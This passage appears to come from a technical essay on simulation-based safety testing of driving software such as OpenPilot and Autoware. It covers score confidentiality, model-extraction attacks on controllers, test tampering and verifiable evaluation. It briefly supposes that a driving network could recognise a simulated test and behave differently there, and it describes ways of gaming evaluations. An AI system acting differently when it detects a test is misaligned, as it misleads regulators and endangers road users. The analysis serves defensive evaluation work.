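CARLA had no radar model at the time, and Norden and colleagues concede that a car with radar might have avoided some of the crashes. They also left out the driver-monitoring system, which disengages OpenPilot when the driver stops paying attention, and did not simulate a human who could brake. These omissions probably make OpenPilot look worse than it was on the road. Running the simulator and OpenPilot in step probably makes it look better, because the software never has to act on late data.

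### How good was the estimate?

The team ran AMS seven times, starting from 450 scenarios each time, and gave plain sampling the same number of simulations. They used about 160,000 random runs as a reference. AMS began to outperform plain sampling at a threshold of about 0.8 seconds and cut variance tenfold at 0.1 seconds. The estimated failure rate was roughly 1 in 10,000 runs.

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the 160,000 reference runs contain only about 16 failures. With exactly 16, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 1 in 17,500 to 1 in 6,200. This is precise enough to confirm that AMS got the order of magnitude right, but not much more.

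AMS produces a collection of failing scenarios but no efficient way to generate new ones, so the team trained a *normalizing flow* on the failures it had found. A normalizing flow is a neural network that transforms a simple distribution, usually a bell curve, to approximate the distribution of a given set of samples. It can generate any number of new scenarios and compute the exact probability density of each, which importance sampling requires to correct the estimate.

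For thresholds of 0.1 seconds or less, the flow produced about 1,000 times as many failures as plain sampling. For all thresholds up to 1 second, its estimates had about 100 times less variance, so plain sampling would need about 100 times as many simulations to be as precise. This comparison was fairer than the one in the earlier test by O'Kelly and colleagues, because plain sampling was given as many runs as the flow and AMS used together.

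The factor of 100 still deserves more caution than the factor of 10. The flow learns only from failures that AMS has found, so if AMS misses a kind of failure, the flow will probably miss it too and still give a low variance estimate. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples and the quality of the random moves limit which failures AMS discovers. The reference offers little protection against missed failures, because a kind that makes up 5% of the total would have a 44% chance of being absent from 16 random failures.

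### From runs to miles

Norden and colleagues converted the result into a rate per mile, using an average speed of 20 metres per second:

20 m/s × 10 s = 200 m per run

200 m × 10,000 runs = 2,000 km ≈ 1,250 miles per failure

The calculation assumes that every run lasts a full ten seconds at average speed, which is harmless. It also models a long drive as a series of separate ten-second scenarios, each with newly sampled weather and five other cars nearby. The modeled drive includes no empty roads, no night driving, and no human taking over from the software.

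If OpenPilot had failed once every 1,250 miles, its 10 million miles on real roads would have included about 8,000 crashes or very near misses. Yet Norden and colleagues note the lack of publicly discussed incidents. Attentive drivers, radar and emptier roads could explain much of the difference, and many near misses would never be reported. But OpenPilot as people used it clearly did not crash once every 1,250 miles.

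The team could compare its results with only one kind of outside figure, disengagement rates, which measure how often a human takes over from the software. Comma AI had claimed one disengagement per hour. At 20 metres per second, that is one every 45 miles, or 28 times as often as the simulated failures. Other companies' claims ranged from one per 1,000 miles at Nuro to one per 11,000 at Waymo. Norden and colleagues made the comparison "with strong caveats", since companies don't publish their definitions of a disengagement. The comparison is also hard to learn anything from because a more cautious safety driver raises the rate even if the car is no worse.

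### Sun, rain and two diagnoses

To see what the failures had in common, the team used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of data varies most. It reduced the failing scenarios from 426 numbers to two, and the points formed four visible clusters:

| | Low relative speed | High relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight | Cluster 1 | Cluster 3 |
| Rain | Cluster 2 | Cluster 4 |

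Crashes ranged from glancing at low relative speed to violent at high relative speed. In one sunlit run, OpenPilot failed to detect the car ahead and rear-ended it, and in a rainy run it misidentified the lane boundaries. Under the team's model of traffic and weather, the median rain failure was twice as likely as the median sunlight failure, although this ranking depends on how much rain the model includes.

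The explanation of these crashes changed between versions of the paper. The December 2019 workshop version calls the vision system the "predominant culprit". The June 2020 revision says, as described earlier, that the vision software correctly reported its uncertainty and the planner failed to act cautiously on it. The workshop version had already recommended more caution under uncertainty, so the revision changed the emphasis rather than reversing the explanation. Still, an engineer who read only the workshop version would probably start by retraining the vision network, even though the revision points to the planner.

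The failure rate was the same under both diagnoses. A tester who knows what the scenario parameters mean could find the four clusters from the scenarios and their scores alone, but deciding between the diagnoses required OpenPilot's source code and debug output.

Some of these failures may be reactions to how CARLA draws glare and rain, which neither diagnosis rules out. All four clusters involve simulated sunlight or rain, and OpenPilot's networks were built for real camera images. Norden and colleagues warn that no search method can correct for an unrealistic rendering engine. Replaying matching footage from real roads through TestPilot's fake camera driver, which accepts recorded images, would have helped to settle the question.

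### Later tests of OpenPilot

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2019 measurement. Later studies of OpenPilot mostly looked for situations where it fails, without estimating how often they occur.

The most useful follow-up added the missing radar. In *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested OpenPilot 0.8.5 in CARLA with both camera and radar. They looked for crashes in which one sensor's output was correct but the software that combines the two, called sensor fusion, chose the wrong one. They found more than 150, including crashes with an alternative fusion method they also tried.

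Many of these happened because OpenPilot assumed no vehicle was ahead whenever the camera's confidence was 50% or less, whatever the radar detected. The only exception was at low speed with something very close. In one run, a car changing lanes hit another and blocked the road. The radar measured the car's position accurately, but the camera's confidence was 49.9%, so OpenPilot kept going and hit it. Radar would therefore not have prevented every crash of the kind seen in 2019, particularly those in which glare or rain lowered the camera's confidence. Zhong and colleagues searched for failures and did not estimate a rate, so it is unknown how many crashes radar would have prevented.

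Their study also measured the value of seeing inside the system. The search used a score that combined the distance to the car ahead, whether there was a crash, and how often the fusion software ignored a correct sensor. It found 23% to 65% more fusion errors than the better of two alternatives, random search and the same search without the fusion information. To confirm the cause, they reran each crash with an idealised fusion method that always picks the more accurate sensor, and kept only the crashes that this prevented. Both the search and the reruns needed access inside the system, which a single outside score does not provide.

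Weng, Zhu and Redmill (2022), in *A Formal Safety Characterization of Advanced Driver Assist Systems*, took a different approach, and applied it to OpenPilot among other systems. They asked from which starting conditions a car can safely follow another one that brakes at a constant rate. A starting condition consists of the gap and the two speeds. Their algorithm begins with a large set of conditions and removes those that lead to a collision. It accepts the remaining set once N runs in a row have stayed inside it:

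N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

Here ε is the highest acceptable probability of leaving the set, and 1 − β is the confidence. For ε = 1% and 99.9% confidence, N is 688. The result is a map of safe gaps and speeds, which gives an engineer more information than an overall rate. But it covers only one manoeuvre, and the tester has to observe the gap and speeds throughout each run.

Other researchers have focused on misleading road surfaces. *LanEvil* (2024) compared OpenPilot's driving on clean and altered versions of the same simulated roads. With road damage, OpenPilot could drift more than 28.5 centimetres sideways within 2.5 seconds in 92% of frames, and tyre marks led it to crash into a wall. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) continues this work, again with OpenPilot in CARLA. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver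 Assistance System* (2025) studies patterns designed to fool OpenPilot's vision. It accounts for automatic emergency braking and human drivers' reactions, and so covers some of what the 2019 test left out.

### Tests of other systems in 2025 and 2026

The closest later counterpart to the 2019 test is a University of Michigan study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system meant to drive without human supervision. Autoware.Universe is widely used in research, but it is not a production system like those of Waymo or Tesla.

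The team ran Autoware for about 3,500 laps through a simulated town with intersections and roundabouts. The other cars made dangerous manoeuvres more often than real drivers do, and the team corrected for this with importance sampling. Autoware crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of human drivers. In the same simulated town, the model of human traffic produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records.

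Autoware's rate is about four times the one estimated for OpenPilot, but the two are not comparable. OpenPilot drove on a highway, and its failures included near misses. Autoware drove in a town and had a big advantage, because the team bypassed its perception software and gave it the exact position of everything. None of its crashes therefore involved the kind of perception errors that contributed to OpenPilot's.

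A separate test put Autoware through 14 standard situations, and it passed 6. One collision was enough to fail a situation, so Autoware failed both the unprotected left turn, where it crashed in under 3% of runs, and the situation with pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, where it crashed in 79%.

The laps also revealed a fault that could easily be missed by looking only at the crash rate. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware replanned its path and then froze. The team reported the fault to the developers, who fixed it.

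*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that several autopilots had accidents in situations that were not among the most critical. Such accidents were much more common among end-to-end autopilots than among modular ones, which have separate components for tasks such as perception and planning. AMS uses near misses to guide its search towards failures, so it may have trouble finding a sudden failure in an easy situation surrounded by safe ones.

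The Michigan team ran only a small demonstration on a production car. They took a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software to a closed track and added only a satellite positioning receiver. Robotic platforms moved a dummy car that turned left across the Tesla's path and a dummy child that crossed the road. The Tesla passed all ten test cases, five of each kind. Liu and colleagues present this as proof that outsiders can run such a test, not as a measurement of Tesla's safety. Even if the ten cases had been drawn at random from such situations, ten passes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26%.

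## What does the number reveal about the system under test?

An outsider can test a car on a closed track without the manufacturer's consent, but a simulation test needs the driving software, so the manufacturer usually has to cooperate. Norden and colleagues consider confidentiality especially important for getting that cooperation. They claim that the precise meaning of X within the simulation and the car's decision-making behaviour both remain "confidential from the testing algorithm".

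This applies only to the algorithm, not to the people who run it. In 2019 the same three authors connected the simulator, chose P0 and read OpenPilot's code. They are also inconsistent about how strong the protection is. In their list of requirements, they write that confidentiality ensures "no leakage of proprietary knowledge" about the design. Later they warn that returning several metrics, or a randomly chosen one, would leak more information, which implies that a single score already leaks some.

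### Searching without knowing what X means

AMS has to draw scenarios from P0, compare the probabilities of two scenarios, and read the score. None of these steps requires information about what the parameters stand for, so the manufacturer can translate X into abstract coordinates z, each of which follows a standard bell curve, and keep the translation secret.

Take the altitude of the sun, which in the OpenPilot test was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 90 degrees. The manufacturer's side computes

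altitude = 90° × Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve that lies below z. If the algorithm sends z = 1, the simulator puts the sun at 76 degrees, and if it sends z = −1, at 14 degrees. The algorithm may notice that scores fall as z falls, and move that way, without learning that it is lowering the sun.

The manufacturer can also rotate the coordinates, so that each number the algorithm sends changes a mixture of sunlight, starting speeds and driver behaviour. Rotation doesn't change the joint density of independent standard normal variables, so random moves that favour no direction work exactly as well as before.

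Hiding the coordinates has little or no effect on how well AMS works, but it makes the failures hard to interpret. A tester could probably still see that OpenPilot's failures form four clusters, and how large each one is, but could not label them "rain" and "sunlight". The manufacturer can translate the failing scenarios back and replay them, so its engineers still benefit. A regulator gets a failure rate and a list of coordinates it can't interpret, and can't check whether P0 resembles real traffic. Corso and colleagues note that hiding the environment along with the system also rules out search methods that need the environment's state.

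### How much information a score can carry

Computers usually store a score as a 64-bit double-precision number, so one score can carry at most 64 bits of information. A log of a 10-second run at 20 steps per second, with 20 channels like position, speed and steering, holds 10 × 20 × 20 = 4,000 such numbers, or 256,000 bits.

A pass/fail result carries much less. For scenarios drawn at random from P0, its average information in bits is

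H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When p is 1 in 10,000, H is about 0.0015 bits. Almost every run passes, so the tester learns almost nothing from one more pass. Even the million runs that plain sampling needs for a 10% error provide only about 1,500 bits, or less than 200 bytes.

A tester who chooses the scenarios can get up to one bit of information from each pass-or-fail result. Suppose a system fails whenever another car cuts in closer than some critical distance between 0 and 50 metres. The tester tries 25 metres, then 12.5 or 37.5 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range. After ten runs, the tester knows the critical distance to within 5 centimetres.

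All these figures are upper bounds. Most of the 64 bits encode digits with no practical meaning. For example, a TTC between 0 and 10 seconds, accurate to a millisecond, has about 10,000 possible values, which take about 13 bits to encode. The channels of a log also contain some of the same information, since speed can be calculated from successive positions. Part of any score reflects physics and the other cars' behaviour rather than the design of the tested system.

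The number of bits revealed also doesn't measure commercial harm. A single bit, such as whether a car crashes in low sun, could cost the manufacturer a lot of sales, while thousands of bits recording a car's exact path on an empty road may be worth nothing to a rival.

### What thousands of scores add up to

A tester who knows what X means can sometimes work out how the system behaves from very few scores. Suppose an obstacle appears D metres ahead of a car travelling at speed v. The car waits τ seconds, then brakes at a constant rate a. If the score is the minimum distance, then

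f = D − vτ − v² / (2a)

With the obstacle at 60 metres, a run at 10 metres per second returns a score of 45 metres, and a run at 20 metres per second returns 10 metres. These scores give two equations with two unknowns, and solving them gives a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared.

Real driving software is far more complicated than this, and the tester has to guess the right formula, although a few more runs would show whether the guess was good. Still, the delay and the braking rate are part of the decision-making behaviour that was supposed to stay confidential. The tester can calculate them only by knowing which inputs are D and v. Protecting the car's behaviour therefore depends largely on hiding the meaning of X, and the confidentiality claim is much weaker if the tester wrote the scenarios.

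When no simple formula fits, the tester can fit a surrogate model to the scores. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untried scenario and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The algorithm fits the model to the runs so far, uses it to choose the next scenarios, runs them and refits the model. It returns all the failures found, the most likely one, and an estimate of p. The tester also keeps the fitted model, which predicts where the system fails, and can use it to answer further questions without more runs.

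Such a map takes more runs to build as the number of parameters grows. A quadratic surrogate, about the simplest kind that can represent a valley, has 325 coefficients for 24 parameters and 91,378 for 426. Without further assumptions, fitting it takes at least as many runs as there are coefficients, and the AMS example for p = 1 in 10,000 used only 29,700. A test of that size would probably map the dangerous region, where AMS concentrates its runs, fairly well and everything else poorly.

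A tester can also use the scores to learn what changed between versions. If the simulation is repeatable and the tester runs the same scenarios on two releases, any difference in the scores comes from the software. Differences that occur only in rain suggest that the manufacturer has changed how the car handles rain. Sitorus and colleagues built their ship test with such comparisons in mind, so the tester can swap one version of the collision-avoidance unit for another and reuse the trained search. These comparisons are very useful to a regulator and would be just as useful to a competitor with the same access.

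### Copying the system

A more ambitious attack, called *model extraction*, tries to build a working copy of the model. *Privacy of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) divides such attacks into those that query the model and those that use side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a computation takes. It also distinguishes copies that perform as well as the original from copies that reproduce its behaviour. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) counts the original's mistakes as part of that behaviour.

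The experiments on copying control policies use much simpler systems than cars. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, used CartPole, a standard exercise in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps from controllers trained with three algorithms, and trained imitations on these records. They then looked for small changes to the sensor readings that made an imitation choose a different action, and tried the same changes on the original. The table gives the average number of successes per 500-step episode.

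| Steps recorded | DQN controller | A2C controller | PPO2 controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 22 | 75 |
| 2,500 | 78 | 151 | 113 |
| 5,000 | 175 | 156 | 174 |

The imitations hadn't trained long enough to balance the pole optimally, but they were good enough to use in attacks on the originals. In another experiment, Behzadan and Hsu used the imitations to train an adversary that decides when to falsify the controller's readings. Even with 1,000 recorded steps, falsifying about 6 to 11 readings per episode lowered the original controllers' scores by more than 475 of a possible 500 points. At 20 steps per second, five 10-second runs would log 1,000 steps.

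Chen and colleagues first identify which algorithm trained the target, using only the target's actions. They trained 50 controllers with each of five algorithms, then trained a classifier to identify the algorithm from a sequence of 200 actions. In CartPole the classifier was right 82% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The test sequences came from the same 250 controllers as the training sequences, which may have inflated the accuracy, but it was still 72% to 80% on controllers trained with altered settings.

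Chen and colleagues then trained copies of the target in CartPole. The copies often earned as much reward as the target when they used the same algorithm, but rarely when they used a different one. The researchers report that their best copies matched 100% of the target's performance and 97% of its behaviour.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that copies a complete driving policy through queries. CartPole has two possible actions and a state of four numbers, so these results are little help in estimating how many queries it would take to copy software that drives from camera images.

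Both attacks also require the system's observations and actions at every step, which a single score does not provide. Two cars that behave identically at the most dangerous moment and differently for the rest of the run get the same score. The 29,700 scores in the AMS example carry at most 1.9 million bits, whereas a network with 10 million 32-bit weights contains 320 million. This makes copying a large network from scores alone look unpromising, though it doesn't prove that copying is impossible, because a useful copy doesn't need the exact weights.

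Other black-box tests do reveal enough for these attacks to be a concern. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a regulator who never sees inside a robot's software but checks complete records of its runs against rules written in temporal logic. The paper's test in a racing game used 100 such records. The records contain states rather than commands, but an observer can often work out the commands from how the states change. The benefit of sharing these records is that the regulator can tell the designer which rules the robot breaks and how badly. Retraining on this feedback raised the compliance rate by an average of 43.8% across six rules.

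A safety test finds failing scenarios directly, whereas Behzadan and Hsu needed a copy to find inputs that would make the original fail. If the tester knows what the coordinates mean, the list of failures is probably more sensitive for the manufacturer than anything a rival could reconstruct about the network.

A single-score test can also leak information through side channels. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists timing as one way to extract a vehicle's vision model. In the OpenPilot test, a crash ended the run early, so a tester who timed the replies could have estimated when each crash happened, which the score does not show. The manufacturer can prevent this by holding back every result until a full-length run would have finished.

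### What the defences cost

No study seems to have examined how to stop an inquisitive tester from using a safety score to learn about the system, but the formulas for plain sampling and AMS give a rough idea of how much the obvious defences would hinder testing.

*Rounding* turns the score into a few grades. Suppose the manufacturer returns five grades, with boundaries placed so that a tenth of all runs fall below the first, and a tenth of the runs that fall below each boundary also fall below the next. AMS then estimates p as a product of four factors of 0.1, instead of fourteen factors of about a half. The table shows how many runs are needed for the 17% error from the earlier example, again for p = 1 in 10,000 and under the same favourable assumptions.

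| What each run returns | Most information per run | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | 64 bits | 29,700 |
| Five grades | 2.3 bits | 34,000 |
| Three grades | 1.6 bits | 73,000 |
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | 340,000 |

Rounding the score to five grades cuts the maximum information per run by 96% and requires only about 15% more runs. The lowest boundary has to be γ, since otherwise the rounding changes what counts as a failure.

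But someone has to know the distribution of scores well enough to place the boundaries. If the first three boundaries each halve the remaining probability, the last factor has to be 1 in 1,250, and AMS needs about 680,000 runs, twice as many as plain sampling. A small pilot test with full scores would help avoid this, but it would reveal those scores.

Returning only pass or fail reduces AMS to plain sampling, which takes more than 11 times as many runs. It also gives less protection than you would expect from 0.0015 bits, because a tester who can choose scenarios freely can use the halving trick.

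*Adding noise* to the scores biases the estimate of p. Suppose the score is robustness in metres, the threshold is zero, and the probability of scoring below any given level halves with each metre that the level drops. If the manufacturer adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of σ metres, the share of noisy scores below zero is p multiplied by

exp( (σ ln 2)² / 2 )

This factor is 1.27 for 1 metre of noise, 2.6 for 2 metres and 8.7 for 3 metres. The estimate is too high because many more runs lie just above the threshold than just below it, so the noise moves more safe runs below the threshold than failed runs above it. To correct for this, a tester who knows σ also needs to know how fast the probability falls near the threshold, which is part of what the test is meant to find out.

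A better design adds noise only to passing scores, keeps them above γ, and reports failures exactly. A poor score doesn't bias AMS as long as the definition of failure stays fixed, so the noise only makes the search less efficient. The noise also has to be the same each time a scenario runs, because otherwise the tester can rerun the scenario and average the noise away.

*Limiting queries* makes the estimate less precise in a predictable way. The error of AMS is proportional to one over the square root of the number of runs, so using a tenth of the runs would raise it from 17% to about 54%. Plain sampling with those 2,970 runs and no failures could show only that p is below about 1 in 1,000. The protection a limit gives is harder to predict. In the CartPole experiment, cutting the recorded steps from 5,000 to 1,000 reduced successful attacks by 98% for one controller but only 57% for another.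 A limit also has to cover all versions and all testers together, since testers can pool their results.

Researchers who study imitation have suggested randomising the system. Behzadan and Hsu propose that a controller pick at random among actions whose expected loss is tolerable, but they concede that this may degrade performance unacceptably. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, train a group of nearly optimal policies whose demonstrations, taken together, are useless to an observer who tries to copy them. Neither idea suits a safety test very well, because the test would measure the failure rate of a different system from the one on sale unless the manufacturer also randomised the cars it sells.

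### Sealed simulation components

Industry already shares simulation models without their source code by using the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), a common standard for connecting models from different suppliers. A model packaged for FMI is called a *Functional Mock-up Unit* (FMU). In *Secure Exchange of Black-Box Simulation Models using Functional Mockup Interface*, Wolf, Schleipen and Frey describe an FMU as a compressed folder containing the model and a file that lists its inputs, outputs and parameters. The model can be included as source code, compiled code or both. Because it may contain the real product's firmware, a supplier may want to keep its workings secret, and can do so by including only the compiled code.

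*Co-simulation* (2017), a survey of the field, points out that this protection lets suppliers give detailed simulations of their components to the companies that integrate them. *Automatic integration of SystemC in the FMI standard for Software-defined Vehicle design* (2025) makes the stronger claim that suppliers can share FMUs without exposing proprietary information.

Exporting a model as an FMU from Simulink, MathWorks' modelling software, does not fully protect the intellectual property in it. The FMI standard specifies nothing about such protection, according to MathWorks' *How to protect intellectual property (IP) with an FMU exported from Simulink?* (2025). Simulink compiles the model and scrambles the names of functions and variables, but MathWorks says the export does not hide constants or add extra encryption. In a controller, the constants can include tuning that took engineers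 months.

Wolf and colleagues accept that someone could in theory reverse-engineer the compiled code, though a supplier can make this harder by obfuscating or encrypting it. A patent by Patel-Schneider, Matei and colleagues (2022), *Machine-learning framework for testing feedback controller robustness*, covers a way to measure this risk. The method turns a readable controller model into an FMU and compiles it into a larger program. The patent then describes software that reconstructs the controller from the compiled code in a form experts can interpret. The patent names only standard types of controller, which are much simpler than a driving system.

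Gil, Baş and colleagues (2025), in *FMI-Based Distributed Co-Simulation with Enhanced Security and Intellectual Property Safeguards*, keep the model on its owner's computer and give the tester an empty FMU that passes messages to it. This protects the code much better than handing it over, but every step of the simulation now involves a message over the network. The team simulated 50 seconds of a wind-turbine test bench, with three models that exchanged data every tenth of a second. The simulation took 3.2 seconds over a wired local network and 94 seconds through a public server from a company network with strict security. With the same delay per step, 29,700 driving runs of 200 steps each, one after another, would take about 11 hours over the local network and 13 days through the public server.

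Both kinds of FMU expose all the model's inputs and outputs to the program that coordinates the simulation, so a tester who controls that program can record the observations and actions that imitation attacks require. A single-score test avoids both this exposure and the delay if the manufacturer runs the entire simulation. The tester sends X once and gets one number back, but cannot see how the manufacturer produced it.

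## Can an outside tester rely on a score it cannot inspect?

The estimate of p assumes that each score is f(X) for the scenario the tester sent, and that the simulated car is the one customers will drive. A tester who sees only the score cannot check either assumption. The more of the test the manufacturer keeps confidential, the more the tester has to trust whoever runs the simulator and computes f.

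### Who could change the number

A manufacturer that runs every part of the test could use a different software version from the one on sale, make the simulated traffic gentler, rerun a bad scenario until it passes, or alter the scores. Even very small changes to the scores can greatly reduce the reported failure rate. In O'Kelly and colleagues' test of the lidar system, about 81 runs per million scored below 0.15 seconds, but only about 12 per million scored below 0.14. Adding a hundredth of a second to every score would cut the reported failure rate at the 0.15-second threshold by a factor of 6.5 without making any single run look odd.

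The same thing can happen by accident. A manufacturer will report too few failures if it measures time-to-collision from the centre of its car when the regulator expects it to be measured from the outline.

A tester can include some scenarios whose outcome follows from physics. If a stationary car appears 5 metres ahead of one travelling at 20 metres per second, with no room to swerve, they will collide, because even hard braking at 10 metres per second squared takes 20 metres. A passing score would expose a problem. But the tester can write such a scenario only if it knows what X means, and the most confidential version of the test hides that. A manufacturer could also leave the scores for obvious crashes unchanged and alter only those just below the threshold.

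If the tester runs a sealed copy of the driving software instead, the tester controls P0, the simulator and f. The copy may still differ from the software in the cars, or behave differently when it detects a test. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. CARLA's images look different enough from camera footage that a driving network could probably learn to tell them apart.

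With a sealed copy, the manufacturer also has to trust the tester not to fail the car for unavoidable crashes, an error that *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* calls *false rejection*. A manufacturer that receives only a failure rate can't tell whether the failures were fair. The opposite error, *false acceptance*, occurs when a test is too easy to reveal anything. For example, a car that drives through a green light at constant speed may be driving well or ignoring the light.

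Rerunning a disputed scenario should settle such arguments, but only if the system behaves consistently. The same paper checked whether a car that completes a manoeuvre also completes it when started from any point along the way. Most of the eight open autopilots tested either failed this check or failed easier tests after passing harder ones.

A third party could host both the manufacturer's software and the regulator's secret scenarios. Neither side alone could then change the result, but both would have to trust the host not to load the wrong version of the software, leak their secrets or favour whoever pays it.

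### Tuning to the test

A manufacturer can also get a misleading score through ordinary engineering. Suppose the regulator uses the same 10,000 scenarios every year, drawn once from P0. The car fails 10 of them, the engineers fix each failure, and the car then passes all 10,000. That result would normally show with 95% confidence that the failure rate p is below about 1 in 3,300. But if each fix works only in the scenario that prompted it, the true rate is still 1 in 1,000. A fresh set of 10,000 scenarios would produce about 10 new failures, and the chance of no failures would be about 1 in 22,000.

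Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, announces its test procedures in advance, so manufacturers can design cars for the results they expect. Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* that a manufacturer could tune a car to react to the standard test dummies but not to pedestrians with different clothing.

Adaptive testing, which Norden and colleagues require, makes this kind of tuning harder. AMS draws fresh scenarios for each version of the car, so it has a good chance of finding a failure that a fix has only shifted to slightly different weather. Fuzzing, which slightly varies fixed scenarios, also catches narrow fixes, but only near the original scenarios.

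Fresh scenarios don't help if the manufacturer can choose which result to publish. A study cited in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) found that one AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best. If a car maker tests 27 equally safe versions with AMS, and each estimate has the 17% error from the earlier example, the lowest estimate will typically be about two standard deviations too low. A true rate of 1 in 10,000 will then look like about 1 in 15,000. To prevent this, the regulator can count every attempt, or test the chosen version once more and use only that result.

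Adaptive testing also can't stop a manufacturer from tuning to a known score. If f is the smallest time-to-collision, engineers can raise it by making the car brake as hard as possible whenever a shadow might be an obstacle. The score will improve even if every scenario is new, but passengers will be thrown against their seat belts. Keeping f secret would make this tuning harder, but engineers need to know what counts as a failure to prevent it.

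### Proving which test was run

The simplest technical remedy is a *signed build*. The manufacturer computes a *hash* of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if the software is altered, and signs the hash. A regulator can then check that the tested software has the same hash as the software in the cars. This shows which version the manufacturer submitted, but not which version produced the score or whether anyone altered the score afterwards.

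A *secure enclave* covers these gaps too. It is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory, so that even the owner of the computer can't read what is inside. Trask and colleagues describe how two parties who don't trust each other can use one:

1. The enclave hashes each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs the hashes with a key derived from secrets that its maker built in.
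2. Each party compares these hashes with the ones it expects, ideally after rebuilding the software from public source code.
3. Each party also sends a random number that has to appear in the signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
4. The parties then send in their secret data, and the enclave releases only the result they agreed on.

In 2026, Google DeepMind let two outside organisations test its commercial language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing the model's weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. An earlier trial in 2024, by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows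 of a public dataset.

Google's pilot of double-blind AI evaluations made it much harder for Google to see the evaluators' prompts, but the evaluators still had to trust Google more than the phrase "double-blind" suggests. Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), says that Google cannot see the prompts, but the technical report qualifies this claim. Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and verified the signed report from the enclave. The evaluators could not inspect all the code, because rewriting the model to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. Outsiders also could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system from source.

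Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than a measurement from the pilot. They found that the main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. The pilot ran on a single H100 graphics processor, and larger models will need enclaves that span many machines.

A driving test could use the same design, with the simulator, scenarios, scoring code and driving software inside the enclave. Nobody appears to have published such a test. This design would prevent an operator from altering scores or swapping versions, but it would not reveal software that recognises the simulator or make an unrealistic simulator more realistic.

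*Zero-knowledge proofs* let someone prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs, and they don't require trust in a chip maker. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses them to show that a model with secret weights achieved a stated score. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, and each proof shows that a model whose weights have this hash produced a given output from a given input. A customer can later ask for a proof that the model in use is the one that passed.

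Checking a proof is quick, but producing it takes far more computing than running the model. South and colleagues demonstrated the method on small image classifiers and small language models, which need a separate proof for each token (roughly, a word fragment) they generate. In the AMS example, 29,700 runs of 200 steps each would require the driving software to make 5.94 million decisions. If each proof took a minute, one computer would need about 11 years to produce them all. The proofs would also have to cover the simulator and the scoring code, since proving that the software computed a steering command correctly doesn't show whether the car crashed.

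To reduce the work involved, South and colleagues suggest that customers demand proofs for only a random sample of outputs. This works if a developer fakes many results, but a manufacturer hiding a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 needs to fake only the failures. In a test that uses plain random sampling, checking 100 runs at random would have a 1% chance of catching a faked result. A 95% chance would take about 30,000 checks.

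### What vehicle regulators ask for

No major regulator would approve a self-driving car based on a single simulation score. European rules require several kinds of evidence, partly because each makes up for weaknesses in the others.

In the EU, a new type of vehicle needs official approval before sale. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, several of whom work for the European Commission, contrast two generations of these rules. Older rules require the car to pass under a few specified test conditions. Newer ones, such as Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 for fully automated vehicles, set requirements over a range of operating conditions without limiting which cases a regulator may test. This makes it much harder to tune a car to the test. Regulators can also retest production vehicles, which helps catch a manufacturer that submitted special software for approval.

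The 2022 regulation also requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests, and reports on how the vehicles perform in service. Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence, but they must show that the simulator is credible, for instance by comparing its results with those of physical tests.

The regulation does contain one overall number, an indicative target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. With ten-second runs, that is about one fatal run in 3.6 billion. Under the favourable assumptions used earlier, AMS would need only about 70,000 runs to estimate such a rate. It would be harder to show that the simulator and P0 are accurate for events this rare. A failure probability could therefore support an application for approval, but evidence of the simulator's accuracy would matter at least as much.

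The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, whose vehicle regulations many countries adopt, has developed a similar approach called the New Assessment/Test Method. It combines simulation, track tests, road tests, audits and in-service monitoring, and the commission has been turning it into a global regulation on automated driving. The EU-funded SUNRISE project built its own framework on the UN method. In *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) explain that measures such as time-to-collision help testers find and prioritise dangerous scenarios in this framework, but are not enough on their own to show that a system is safe.

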